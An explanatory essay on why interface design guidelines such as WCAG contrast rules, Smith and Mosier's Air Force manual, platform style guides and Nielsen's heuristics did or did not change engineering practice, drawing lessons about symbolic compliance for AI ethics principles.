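# Why interface design guidelines did or did not change engineering practice, and what this shows about AI ethics principles

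## What design guidelines are and what it takes for one to be followed

A design guideline is a written recommendation about how to design something, which its reader may or may not have a duty to follow. Since the 1970s, researchers, companies and governments have published sets of guidelines for computer interfaces (the screens, menus and forms through which people operate software), ranging from a list of ten maxims to manuals with close to a thousand entries. Some of these changed what engineers build, but many did not. The reasons also matter for AI ethics principles, the newer statements of values such as fairness and transparency that AI developers publish and say they follow.

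Take one rule: text must stand out from its background. It appears in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops the web's technical standards, has published since 1999 to make websites usable for disabled people. The second version of WCAG consists of success criteria, single testable requirements that W3C grades at level A, AA or AAA, with AAA the most demanding. As W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* sets out, ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 and large text 3:1, on a scale from 1:1 to 21:1 that compares the luminance of the two colours. The aim is that people with moderately low vision can read a page without contrast-enhancing assistive technology. (Assistive technology is software or hardware, such as a screen reader, that disabled people use to operate a computer.)

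### From the document to the screen

Suppose a developer is building a sign-up form, and the designer wants the hint inside the empty email box to be pale grey. W3C applies the criterion to hints of this kind. Several people have to act for the finished form to meet it, and any of them may fail to do so.

The developer may never have heard of the rule on text contrast. A browser displays faint text just as it displays dark text, so nothing in ordinary work alerts the developer to the rule.

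A developer who has heard of the contrast guideline may still get it wrong. W3C exempts inactive controls, such as a submit button that does nothing until the user completes the form, and someone who half remembers this could easily think a hint in an empty box is exempt too. The 4.5:1 threshold is also easy to misapply. The grey that web designers write as #777777 has a ratio of about 4.48:1 on white, which a tool that rounds to one decimal place will display as 4.5. W3C still counts it as a failure, as it would even 4.499:1. One shade darker, #767676, passes. Testers who follow the U.S. Access Board's *Contrast*, a federal test procedure, have to use tools that do not round.

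Companies also rewrite the rule for their own staff. *Contrast (Minimum)*, from the education publisher Pearson, lists only large text, decoration and logos as exceptions. It is easier to read than W3C's original, but it omits the allowance for bold text from 14 points upwards, which makes it stricter. It also omits W3C's warning that a logo is not exempt if the page's author has simply chosen to fade it, which makes it looser.

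The task may also not fit the rule. Text over a photograph has no single background colour, so the developer has to decide whether to darken the picture, box the text or move it. Smith and Mosier (1986), in *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software*, a compilation for the US Air Force, called this work "tailoring". A team selects the guidelines that bear on its system and turns each into a specific design rule. In one of their examples, the guideline is that every display should have a unique identification. One team could use a bold title centred on the top line and another a capitalised title in the upper left corner, and both would be right. If nobody chooses for the whole team, each designer chooses alone and the displays are inconsistent. Smith and Mosier concluded that managers can enforce only the specific rules, not the general guidelines, and that each project needs someone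 with the authority to grant exceptions.

Next, someone senior may overrule the developer because the pale grey is a brand colour and the marketing department wants to keep it. W3C foresaw this objection and gave brand colours no exemption outside logos, but that helps only if someone at the company can win the argument with marketing.

Suppose the grey hint survives all this and goes live. An audit, in which people or software check a product or organisation against stated requirements, might catch it. But Pearson's instructions are to "spot test" text around a site, which can miss one hint in one box. Even if the audit does catch the fault and lists it, the company may leave it unfixed because companies that do so face no consequences.

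A toolkit removes most of these steps. Toolkits are sets of ready-made interface parts, such as buttons, menus and forms, that developers reuse. If the toolkit's email box already has a dark enough hint, a developer who has never heard of the criterion will still produce a form that meets it. But if the toolkit's grey is too pale, every form built from it has the same fault.

Research on doctors suggests that it is easy to blame the wrong step when a guideline is not followed. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 76 studies and found seven kinds of barrier. Doctors did not know that a guideline existed, did not know its content, disagreed with it, doubted that they could carry it out, doubted that it would work, kept to old habits, or met outside obstacles such as lack of time. Of the 120 surveys in those studies, 70 asked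 about only one kind of barrier and none asked about more than five. A survey that covers only awareness cannot detect the other barriers. Only three surveys measured both awareness of a guideline and familiarity with its content, and in all three more doctors lacked familiarity than awareness. The seven barriers match the path of the grey hint quite closely, although anyone can measure a colour choice in the code and most of what happens in a consultation cannot be checked that way.

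### Heuristics, guidelines, style guides, standards and laws

Texts called "guidelines" differ greatly in how specific they are and in who backs them. The sample wordings below are invented, except for the ratio in the standards row.

| Kind of text | How specific it is | Who stands behind it | A contrast rule in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A short, general rule of thumb for judging an interface | Its author | "Text should be easy to read" |
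| Guideline | A recommendation that designers still have to adapt to the task | The author or organisation that publishes it | "Text should contrast strongly with its background" |
| Style guide | Detailed instructions on how interfaces on one platform or in one company should look and behave | The company that owns the platform or employs the developers | "Hint text uses colour #595959" |
| Standard | Requirements that a product either meets or does not | A recognised body that has adopted the text | "Contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1" |
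| Law | Anything from a named threshold to a single undefined word | The state, through regulators and courts | "Public websites must be accessible" |

Heuristics are informal by design. Jakob Nielsen, the usability specialist whose ten heuristics are the best-known set, describes them in *Ten Usability Heuristics* as closer to rules of thumb than specific guidelines. The list is hard to violate because anyone may rewrite it. In *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023), Nielsen invites readers to make it their own and links to other people's versions, including a set of memes and a three-page comic book.

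A standard, by contrast, is a document that rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognised body, according to *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's national standards body, HZN. WCAG is a standard in this sense, despite the word "Guidelines" in its name. International standards also follow fixed rules of wording. Under ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011), "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation, and drafters may not use "must" instead, because readers could mistake it for a legal duty.

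Course notes from the University of Cape Town describe standards as having high authority and needing little interpretation, and guidelines as having less authority and needing an expert to interpret them. Many texts fit this pattern, but not all. WCAG is precise to the third decimal place, yet W3C cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. A law can be backed by the state and still depend on a word that nobody has defined. A text like WCAG gets much of its power when a legislature writes it into law, which combines precision with authority. Conformance means meeting the requirements of a standard, while compliance means obeying a law.

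### Knowing, conforming and benefiting

After a guideline comes out, more people may know the text, more products may conform to it, and users may be better off. People often treat evidence of one of these changes as evidence of the next.

People can know about a guideline, and even agree with it, without following it. Pathman and colleagues (1996), in *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance*, sent questionnaires to 3,014 family doctors and paediatricians in nine US states, and about two-thirds replied. Of those who replied, 98.4% knew of the recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, 70.4% agreed with it, 77.7% had adopted it and 30.1% adhered to it. A campaign to raise awareness could have increased it by at most 1.6 percentage points. For a newer whooping cough vaccine, the largest drop came earlier, between awareness and adoption,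 as 89.8% knew the recommendation, 46.3% had adopted it and 35.2% adhered to it. The doctors were reporting their own behaviour, so actual adherence may have been lower.

People can also follow a guideline without agreeing with it, as about 11% of the doctors in that survey did with the hepatitis B recommendation. Cabana and colleagues note that behaviour can change without any change in knowledge or attitudes, though they expect such change to be less durable. A toolkit with good defaults changes behaviour in this way, and whether the effect lasts depends on whether anyone later replaces the toolkit.

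Conforming to a guideline doesn't guarantee that users benefit, as W3C acknowledges in the case of contrast. Browsers may draw very thin fonts in a much fainter colour than the one in the code, so text can meet the contrast requirement and still be hard to read. A page with faint text can also conform if it offers a clearly visible control that switches to stronger contrast, which doesn't help readers who never notice the control. W3C chose the 4.5:1 ratio to compensate for eyesight of about 20/40, typical at around the age of 80, but someone with 20/80 vision needs roughly 7:1, the ratio in the stricter AAA criterion. A form with legible hints may also still reject valid email addresses. Smith and Mosier held that designs need testing with real users, however carefully the guidelines are applied.

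A rise in two of the three together also doesn't prove that the guideline's text caused the change. Contrast could improve across thousands of sites because pale grey went out of fashion in the same year that a conference made WCAG famous.

### Symbolic compliance

The losses so far have been accidents or lost arguments. Sociologists of organisations have described a more systematic kind, in which an organisation publicly adopts a rule but its daily work does not change. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from what its members do all day. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures both to coordinate work, as the usual theory held, and because society regards the structures as proper. Adopting them, they argued, brings legitimacy, funds and a better chance of survival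 whether or not the structures help the work.

General rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would document the misfit. Organisations therefore tend to "decouple" their formal structure from the work: they leave goals vague, delegate to professionals, and make inspection a formality. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count the patients they treat but avoid collecting data on how many are cured. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith and overlook discrepancies.

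Meyer and Rowan expected this less where outsiders can easily judge an organization's output. There, efficiency matters more and formal structure stays closer to the actual work. They point out that customers and governments can inspect each car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Some interface rules are also easier to check than others. Anyone can measure the contrast of grey hint text, but people can disagree about whether a form is "easy to use".

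Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and organisations, applied the idea to US civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, she argued in a 1992 article that firms end up deciding for themselves what a law means when it is ambiguous, regulates procedures and is weakly enforced. Firms responded to the Act by creating new offices and grievance procedures, and other firms copied whichever responses survived in court. Dobbin and Sutton (1998) traced the same growth in 279 organisations, which created personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments in response to new employment law. Middle managers later forgot the legal origin and defended the departments as good business.

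Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found in *When Organizations Rule* that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies had become symbols that shaped how judges thought about compliance. A firm could point to its procedure, and a judge might not ask whether it worked. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of obeying a rule without changing the work the rule concerns. For the sign-up form, it would mean posting an accessibility policy on the website and naming an accessibility officer while leaving the grey hint as it was.

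It is harder to establish how much of corporate antidiscrimination policy is symbolic. Edelman points out in *Working Law* that virtually all companies now have such policies, while women and minorities remain scarce in senior posts and tend to earn less. Those gaps have several causes and might have been wider without the policies, which Edelman counts as some progress. The evidence on how courts treat procedures is more direct.

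An organisation can also follow its policy sincerely without achieving the policy's aim. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this a gap between means and ends, and distinguished it from the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan studied. They thought the means-ends gap was more common and more consequential, and warned that monitoring in such cases can draw resources away from an organisation's core goals. In interface design, a policy-practice gap means that the product does not follow the guidelines, and a means-ends gap means that it follows them but does not serve its users as intended.

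### Five questions

Five questions about any guideline follow from the path of the grey hint and from the work on organisations.

- Can the rule be checked? Two testers with the same colours will get the same contrast ratio. Two testers asked whether a page is "clear" may not agree, and then the organisation's own view tends to prevail.
- Does it reach people while they work? Smith and Mosier doubted that many designers would read a whole book of guidelines, and wanted the rules always within reach. A toolkit goes further and puts the rule into the material itself.
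- Who checks? A developer, a colleague, a customer, a paid auditor and a regulator have different skills and different reasons to find a fault or miss one.
- What follows from failure? The answer may be a delayed release, a lost contract, a lawsuit, a bad headline or nothing at all.
- Who inside the organisation is responsible? Someone has to translate the rule, rule on exceptions and hold out against the marketing department. An officer with a title and no power to stop a release may be part of the ceremony.

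AI ethics has the same problem, but more severely. "Our systems should be fair" is as open to interpretation as the word "discrimination" was in 1964, and the company that builds the system usually decides what it means. Many AI ethics principles are also public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep, so Edelman's condition of weak enforcement holds from the start. And while users can see that a hint is too pale, they have no comparable way to see whether a model treated their loan application fairly.

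## Guideline manuals and style guides from the 1980s and 1990s

In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis, two researchers at IBM, published a paper that tested how much designers knew about usability before anyone handed them a guideline. They had asked designers and developers to write down the steps they would recommend for designing an office system, and looked for three principles in the answers:

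- Early focus on users and tasks: find out who will use the system and for what work, by dealing with these people directly.
- Empirical measurement: let intended users try simulations and prototypes early, and record how they perform.
- Iterative design: fix the problems that testing reveals, then test again, as often as necessary.

Few people named all three. *The 1984 Olympic Message System* (Gould, Boies and colleagues, 1987) reports that 26% of 450 respondents mentioned none and another 35% mentioned only one. *Guerrilla HCI*, an essay on cheap usability methods, reports that 16% mentioned all three, which leaves about 23% who mentioned two.

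Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, notes that the respondents had chosen to attend talks and classes on human factors (the study of how people work with machines) at IBM. They presumably cared more about users than their colleagues did, so the shares among all designers may have been lower still. But listing design steps on a blank sheet of paper is hard, and a designer who routinely shows drafts to users could forget to include that step.

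Gould and colleagues often heard that their principles were obvious or that everybody already followed them. Yet the talks they attended about how teams had developed their systems described something quite different from what Gould and colleagues recommended. Designers said they had meant to follow the principles but practical obstacles had prevented them. A few mistakenly thought they were following them.

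Gould's team tried the principles out by building a voice mail system for the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles. A small group built it in eight months, in 12 languages, and revised the English guide for athletes more than 200 times in response to tests. About 40% of the Olympians used the system at least once, and it never went down entirely. But the team was assessing its own method, and Cockton argues that the IBM researchers misread why they succeeded and that their successes owed far more to basic design practice.

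Cockton also sees the principles as a means of winning control. Gould and Lewis wanted a single group to take charge of a product's whole interface, including manuals and training, and usability groups at Digital, Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft later sought similar control. If that is right, the principles changed practice partly by giving these groups an argument for more authority, whether or not ordinary developers learned them.

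### The Air Force manual

Smith and Mosier, who worked for the MITRE Corporation under an Air Force contract, collected as much specific advice as they could find. They had little to start from. A popular design handbook of nearly 1,000 pages had three pages on information processing and did not list computer systems in its index. The US military's main human engineering standard dealt almost entirely with hardware until a 1981 revision added nine pages on software. Only 17 of the 564 works in a Navy-sponsored bibliography on human-computer interaction offered design guidelines.

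Yet system designers in Smith and Mosier's survey estimated that the user interface made up 30 to 35% of a system's operational software. In one data entry program, simple improvements such as consistent wording and explicit error messages made users 25% faster and cut errors by 25%.

MITRE produced five collections of guidelines for the Air Force between 1980 and 1984, each larger than the last. The 1986 edition had 944 guidelines in six areas: data entry (199), data display (298), sequence control (184), user guidance (110), data transmission (83) and data protection (70). Sequence control covers how users direct the system from one step to the next, and user guidance includes prompts and error messages.

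Every entry has a number, a title and a one-sentence guideline. Smith and Mosier added the other parts where they thought them useful. The sample below uses a guideline they mention in their introduction. The rest of the sample illustrates the format and is not text from the manual.

| Part of the entry | Purpose | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | Lets people cite and find the entry | 2.9/1 Unique identification |
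| Guideline | States the advice in general terms | Each display should have a unique identification |
| Example | Shows one way to follow it | A title line that reads PERSONNEL RECORD |
| Exception | Names a case where the advice does not hold | A one-line error message |
| Comment | Gives the reasoning or a way to interpret it | A user who phones for help can name the display |
| References | Cites earlier works, some by letter code | EG, for a 1975 IBM report by Engel and Granda |
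| Cross-references | Points to related entries in other sections | An entry on help messages |

Most of the advice was based on judgement. Smith and Mosier warned that a citation did not mean a guideline had convincing data behind it, since only some of the works they cited reported systematic data collection. They still thought it better to publish such guidelines than to wait for research. In their survey, most people concerned with interface design preferred getting a complete set of guidelines immediately, much of it based on judgement, to getting a partial set based on research.

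In 2005 Jakob Nielsen's group retested 60 of the 1986 guidelines and found 54 still valid, according to a passage that the programmer Jeff Atwood quotes on the blog Coding Horror. The group concluded that nearly 70% of the whole collection was still correct and relevant, and that most of the rest covered technologies designers rarely use any more. So if the manual had little effect on some projects, bad advice is unlikely to be the main reason.

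Smith and Mosier (1985) asked people who had received an earlier edition of their guidelines how they had used it. They reported in *Application of Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* that the recipients generally considered guidelines useful but had significant problems applying them. The recipients said they had applied only 40% of the guidelines.

That figure does not measure disobedience, because teams can have good reasons not to apply a guideline. A system without menus has no use for the 36 guidelines on menu selection, some guidelines conflict with others, and a team short of time may sensibly apply only the most important ones. The figure is also self-reported, and people who had asked for or received such a report were probably more interested than most. A more worrying result is that only 58% could find the guidance they needed, according to *Setting the standard*,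 a newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International that presents the survey as a design exercise.

The remedy was the tailoring described earlier, in which a project turns general guidelines into its own specific rules. Smith and Mosier wanted analysts, human factors specialists, software designers and managers to do this together before anyone designed a screen. The team would write the rules down, give the important ones more weight, and check the finished design against them. They admitted that this could mean extra work, at least at first.

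Smith and Mosier also thought that an outside body, such as the Air Force as customer, should require its contractors to set rules and then review those rules, rather than impose its own. This protects a project from rules that don't fit it, but it depends on the customer insisting on the process. They offered the manual itself for optional use.

Nielsen's ten heuristics and the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 9241 series both succeeded Smith and Mosier's manual, but only the ISO series kept its detail. Nielsen and Molich (1990) observed in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* that developers found collections of about a thousand rules intimidating, and the heuristics were a reaction to that length. ISO 9241 has separate parts on menus, forms, command languages and other topics, and Bevan (2009), in *International Standards for Usability Should Be More Widely Used*,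 describes it as the heir to Smith and Mosier's legacy. Designers can conform to the series by following every relevant guideline and justifying each one they leave out.

ISO's backing did not make the guidelines popular. Bevan calls them hard for designers to use and slow to check, and even a 20-page ISO standard on design process cost $110. Some companies also tried to keep standards weak. When ISO first drafted a standard for reporting how usable a product was, a large US company threatened to have it rejected unless ISO rewrote the requirements as guidelines. In Bevan's experience, standards have the most impact when a law or a contract cites them.

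### How designers used the text

Around 1990, several researchers observed designers using written guidelines to complete a task. Tetzlaff and Schwartz (1991), in *The use of guidelines in interface design*, studied designers developing interfaces with a style book that was still changing. The designs generally conformed to the style book, but the designers had significant difficulty interpreting its guidelines. They wanted to get on with the task and were impatient with anything that seemed irrelevant. They relied heavily on the pictures and often ignored the accompanying text.

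In the same year Henrik Thovtrup and Jakob Nielsen tested a standard of only two pages. According to Human Factors International, participants in their laboratory study designed an interface for an invented company, using the company's standard and an example of a system that conformed to it. Thovtrup and Nielsen checked the designs against a list of the elements that the standard specified, and the designs complied with only 71% of them. This happened even though no marketing department was pushing for something else. Because the standard was so short, length can't have been the whole problem with the Air Force manual.

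Thovtrup and Nielsen also studied 15 in-house developers at a mid-sized Danish software company with a 57-page standard. The developers liked having a standard and preferred it to looser recommendations because it saved them from arguing about small details in meetings. But when they checked a design against the standard, they missed real violations and reported others that did not exist. Many of the false reports came from the standard's screenshots. A screenshot might illustrate a single rule, but the developers treated everything in it as required.

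Smith and Mosier had warned of a similar problem, that readers might take an example as the full meaning of a guideline. Readers at the Danish company seem to have learned more from the pictures than from the rules, including some things nobody had intended to teach.

More than half of the Danish developers said the rules were hard to remember, and just as many said that good programming tools would make the standard more valuable. Two other studies suggest that these 15 developers were not unusual. In *Effects of Level of Abstraction and Presentation Media on Usability*, Williges and Reaux found that software engineers detected fewer than half of the guideline violations in an interface, and that violations were harder to spot when the guidelines were abstract. In a study by de Souza and Bevan, designers who worked with a draft ISO standard on menus were unsure how to interpret 30% of its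 rules and broke 11%. These findings are a problem for any company that relies on developers to check their own work.

One response was to make guidelines easier to search. Williges and Reaux found that engineers used guidelines more when they could read them on a computer than on paper. The first commercial tool for working with guidelines, NaviText SAM, came out in 1989, according to Vanderdonckt (1999), in *Development milestones towards a tool for working with guidelines*. Vanderdonckt catalogued 938 sources of guidelines published before June 1994, and thought that even experienced people had difficulty getting at them. But a search tool helps only someone who already suspects that a rule exists. Tetzlaff and Schwartz instead recommended that designers depend on written guidelines as little as possible, and that guidelines mainly cover what toolkits and interactive examples cannot convey.

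### Style guides that came with toolkits

The companies behind the main computer platforms were already writing interface guidelines. Apple published its Human Interface Guidelines for the Macintosh. In 1987, IBM published Common User Access, a set of rules meant to make programs on its mainframes and personal computers work alike. The Open Software Foundation, a consortium of Unix computer makers, published a style guide for Motif, its graphical interface for Unix.

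Each had accompanying software. The Macintosh had the Toolbox, a set of built-in routines that drew and operated windows, menus and buttons. On IBM's personal computers, the Presentation Manager of the OS/2 operating system supplied parts that behaved largely as Common User Access prescribed. Motif consisted of a library of parts and a window manager as well as the style guide.

Under one rule about buttons, a user who presses the mouse on a button should be able to cancel the action by sliding the pointer off before letting go. Without a toolkit, a developer has to write code that draws the button, detects the press, darkens the button, tracks the pointer, lightens the button again if the pointer leaves, and runs the command only if the user lets go inside. A developer who has never read the rule would probably run the command as soon as the user presses the mouse, because that takes the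 least code. With a toolkit, the developer only has to create the button and specify its label and command. The toolkit does everything else, and the developer has to write extra code to break the rule.

Users come to expect the behaviour that a toolkit makes standard. *Consistency and Other Hobgoblins* (2000), a post on the programmer's blog *Joel on Software*, gives the example of text selection. People who have learned that double-clicking selects a word will try it in a program they have never seen, and the post argues that a program that does something else has a usability problem. A program that uses the platform's standard text box avoids this problem even if nobody on the team has thought about it. A toolkit therefore makes the rule the easiest thing to build and makes exceptions stand out to customers.

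Platforms supplied the toolkit and the style guide together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the uniformity. None of the studies above compared developers who had only a toolkit with developers who had only a text. The studies show how much designers miss when they work from text alone, and that some designers asked for tools. Much later, automated scans of web pages let researchers compare error rates between frameworks, which comes closer to measuring the effect of ready-made parts.

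The text did matter, however, when the toolkit was being built. Somebody had to decide that sliding the pointer off a button cancels the press, and write that down so that the toolkit's programmers, and later its imitators, would all do the same. When a written rule only needs to reach the programmers of a toolkit, far fewer people have to be convinced, and they have more time to study it than an application team with a deadline.

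This worked only within each platform, because the platform's owner controlled both the guidelines and the software. Bevan notes that an early-1990s attempt to write a common standard for the "drivability" of graphical interfaces failed, and that many manufacturers saw usability as something to compete on.

### What toolkits leave out

A toolkit supplies buttons but does not determine their labels. Human Factors International describes a web portal where the search buttons on a single page had four different labels, including "Get" and "Go", though each could have been a standard button.

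Inconsistent wording can slow users down more than an odd-looking button does. *Visual & Textual Consistency Checking Tools for Graphical User Interfaces*, by Mahajan and Shneiderman, reports an experiment with 60 people in which those using consistent wording worked 10 to 25% faster. An earlier experiment, also with 60 people, varied the colour, position and size of buttons in a billing program, and the effect was about 5%. The two experiments used different programs, so the comparison is only rough. Toolkits set a button's colour and size by default but leave the wording to the developer.

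Later in the 1990s, when developers could assemble a program from ready-made parts in a few weeks, Mahajan and Shneiderman complained that the development tools did not detect inconsistent layout or terminology. They noted that usability testing tends to miss inconsistencies, and that nobody can realistically check every dialog box in a large application by hand. They built Sherlock, a set of programs that compared hundreds of dialog boxes at once and listed variations in wording, capitalisation, colour and button size. Sherlock could only list differences, so a designer still had to decide which ones mattered.

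A toolkit also does not settle the order of steps in a task. A sign-up form built entirely from standard parts can ask for the same address twice, or show the price only on the last screen. Some organisations tried to go further by supplying templates for whole tasks. Human Factors International recommends that developers identify what the user is trying to do, pick the template for that task and adapt it. At IBM, a group that included Gould built ITS, which kept an application separate from its interface and generated the interface from style rules that the computer could carry out. A style expert could write the rules once for a whole family of applications. Mahajan and Shneiderman reported that ITS had produced only demonstration applications, though Cockton counts systems built with it among the IBM group's successes.

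### Grudin's case against consistency

Smith and Mosier called consistency the one objective experts agreed on. Style guides, toolkits and tools like Sherlock all promote it. In 1989 Jonathan Grudin, a researcher at the computer industry consortium MCC, argued in a technical report that consistency was a poor design principle.

Norman (1989), in *consistency*, a post to an online discussion group, passed on Grudin's own summary of the argument. Grudin argues in part that "be consistent" does not specify what to be consistent with. A designer abbreviating two dozen command names could truncate each one, drop its vowels or reduce it to a single letter. All three methods are consistent, and the best one depends on what the users are doing.

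Consistency can also produce a worse design. A proposed international standard would have put the arithmetic keys along the top of the numeric keypad in the order people learn them (plus, minus, times, divide). But people who enter numbers all day mostly use the zero, Enter and plus keys, and this layout would have put plus as far as possible from the other two. The usual layout puts plus directly above Enter because of how hands move and what the work requires.

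Grudin's third point came from experience inside companies. Careless inconsistencies are easy to fix, he wrote, because everyone sees the problem once somebody points it out. The stubborn problems arise when developers make the interface consistent with the way they built the software. Mahajan and Shneiderman recount his example of a system that stored a folder as a list of pointers to documents. Informal studies suggested that users who selected a folder and chose "print" expected to get the documents. The system's architects argued for printing the list, since printing a document prints its contents and the folder's contents were a list.

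Defenders of consistency replied that it still helps people, above all when they are learning. In a follow-up post, *Re: consistency*, Grudin (1989) accepted that many forms of it do. But he thought that his critic Ralph Hill had stretched the word to mean doing the best thing in every situation, a definition too broad to dispute or to use. He had seen the same problem at a two-day workshop on consistency in 1988, where the participants spent several hours trying to find a definition that covered every good design and excluded every bad one, then gave up.

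The debate continued in a research journal in 1992. Grudin (1992), in *Consistency, Standards, and Formal Approaches to Interface Development and Evaluation*, commented on the work of the ITS group, and Wiecha (1992), in *ITS and User Interface Consistency*, responded on behalf of the system. Norman took a middle position. He thought that the many design rules sometimes conflict, and that consistency should then give way to a more important principle. Microsoft's *How To Avoid Foolish Consistency*, a column on its developer site, gives similar advice, with the example of a driving game and a Pac-Man game that would both suffer from sharing one set of controls.

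The experiments on wording and layout do not refute Grudin, because they tested the consistent use of words, colours and positions within a program, which he did not oppose. In one of them, the National Library of Medicine's revised, more consistent system did better than the original on five of twenty tasks and worse on one. Grudin objected to consistency, for example with the software's structure, when it conflicts with what the user is trying to do.

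Grudin also allowed one exception, writing that "Be consistent" is a good rule of thumb for someone who knows relatively little about the users and their work. That describes toolkit programmers fairly well, since they cannot know what every future application will be for. Uniform buttons and menus are a sensible choice for them. An application team can find out who its users are, as Gould and Lewis had urged, so it has less excuse for settling every question from the style guide.

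Even a platform's basic rules can be wrong for some work. Apple's guidelines strongly endorsed one direction for a window's contents to move when the user clicks a scroll arrow. According to Mahajan and Shneiderman, an experiment that Grudin published with Frederiksen and Laursen in 1995 showed that following this rule could lead to poor design for certain tasks. Those designs would have passed an audit against Apple's guidelines.

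## Nielsen's usability heuristics

Around 1990 few software companies tested their interfaces on users. Nielsen and Molich cite a 1989 survey of Danish companies that developed software, in which 6% asked users to think aloud while trying out a program and none used any other test or formal analysis. Usually somebody looked at the screens and gave an opinion. Most researchers thought this an inferior way to evaluate anything, and collections of rules like Smith and Mosier's were too long to help reviewers. Nielsen and Molich studied this kind of evaluation anyway because they thought research should go into methods that companies were likely to use.

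Nielsen and Molich already had a short list of heuristics. In 1989 they were teaching a course on interface design at the Technical University of Denmark and needed a way to classify faults when they marked student exercises. Nielsen (2024) admits in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics* that the list was a matter of opinion, and it came from the two of them talking at a table. The version in their 1990 paper has nine entries, such as "Provide feedback" and "Prevent errors", and they could explain all nine in a single lecture. One is "Be consistent", the rule that Grudin had attacked the year before. The rule does less harm in a review, because a reviewer only needs a prompt to look for problems, whereas a designer needs to know what to be consistent with.

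### How a heuristic evaluation works

Heuristic evaluation turns the list into a procedure. In the mid-1990s two staff members of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tried it on a prototype of the bureau's website, which had just over 100 pages. Levi and Conrad, in *A Heuristic Evaluation of a World Wide Web Prototype*, describe the steps:

1. They wrote a project overview and a list of eight heuristics, adapted from Nielsen's list and from work on hypertext, and spent 45 minutes explaining both to the evaluators.
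2. Each evaluator inspected the prototype alone for about an hour and a half, pointing out problems and naming the heuristic that each one violated. An experimenter took notes.
3. The evaluators met for another hour and a half and combined their findings into one list.
4. Each evaluator received the combined list by e-mail and rated every problem from 0 (not a usability problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that the team must fix before release).

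On a live project, the rated list would then go to the developers. Evaluators inspect alone before they meet because Nielsen and Molich believed that people who inspect together lead each other to the same faults.

The exercise took each evaluator about four hours. Levi and Conrad ran it twice, once with four interface specialists from the bureau and once with four developers who had worked on the prototype. The specialists listed 102 violations and the developers 64, though one specialist accounted for much of the difference. Nobody in either group named a problem with the site's overall structure, which Levi and Conrad took to be a limit of the method. Several evaluators also found faults that fitted none of the eight heuristics. The revised list added a ninth, "Don't lie to the user", about misleading links.

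### What one evaluator misses

In experiments reported in 1990, Nielsen and Molich tested how well people without usability expertise could find problems in an interface. Each evaluator studied an interface and wrote a report, which Nielsen and Molich compared with their own list of its problems. They had to lengthen their lists because evaluators kept finding problems they had missed.

| Interface | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share found by one evaluator |
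|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, a Danish information service shown on screens | 37 computer science students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, an invented service for looking up the owner of a phone number | 77 readers of a Danish computer magazine | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a bank's automated telephone line | 34 computer science students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a telephone line for bus information | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

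Groups did much better than single evaluators. Nielsen and Molich drew random groups from the data by computer and counted a problem as found if any member had reported it. Five people typically found about two thirds of the known problems, and adding people beyond ten helped little. Groups helped because evaluators missed different problems. Some of the weakest found problems that most people overlooked, and some of the best missed obvious ones. But the groups never met, so the figures hold only if someone can merge several reports without error.

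Evaluators' skill also made a large difference. Nielsen's *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (1992) compares three groups who examined the transcript of one telephone call to a bank. The caller wants to move $1,000 from savings to checking. The system makes the caller type in a ten-digit account number, give the amount in cents and confirm the transfer before telling them that they have no access to this function. Of the transcript's 16 usability problems, individual students without usability training found 22% on average, usability specialists 41%, and specialists who also knew telephone interfaces 60%. Five students together would find about half of the problems, and two of the telephone specialists would find 81%.

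However, more than half of the students spotted each of the three worst problems, including the late error message. Across six interfaces, evaluators were more likely to find a given major problem than a given minor one, but their lists contained about twice as many minor problems because interfaces have more of them.

### The formula and the number five

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted one curve to the results of five user tests and six heuristic evaluations. Let p be the probability that one evaluator finds an average problem. The evaluator then misses it with probability 1 − p. If the evaluators work independently, all i of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^i, so the share of problems that at least one of them finds is

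1 − (1 − p)^i

Across the studies, the mean probability p that one evaluator would find a given problem was 0.31. Three evaluators would therefore find about 67% of the problems (1 − 0.69³), and five would find about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵).

People often cite these percentages as a rule, but they hold only where p is near 0.31. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, p ranged from 0.12, in a user test of an office suite, to 0.58, for the telephone specialists who read the bank transcript. At 0.12, five people find 47% of the problems, and fifteen are needed to find 85%. At 0.58, three people find 93%.

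The value of p depends on both the evaluators and the interface. On the same bank transcript it was 0.21 for the students and 0.58 for the telephone specialists, so the choice of evaluators alone can nearly triple it. It is higher for a rough early design, which has glaring faults that anyone can see, than for a polished one. Evaluators tend to overlook a missing feature in a paper mock-up, but they get stuck without it in a running program. Spoken messages are gone before anyone can study them, which probably explains the poor results for the two telephone lines in 1990.

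The formula also gives the problems found only as a share of the total, and nobody knows the total. Fifteen users of the office suite ran into 145 problems, and 76 of those affected only one user, which suggests that a sixteenth user would have found more.

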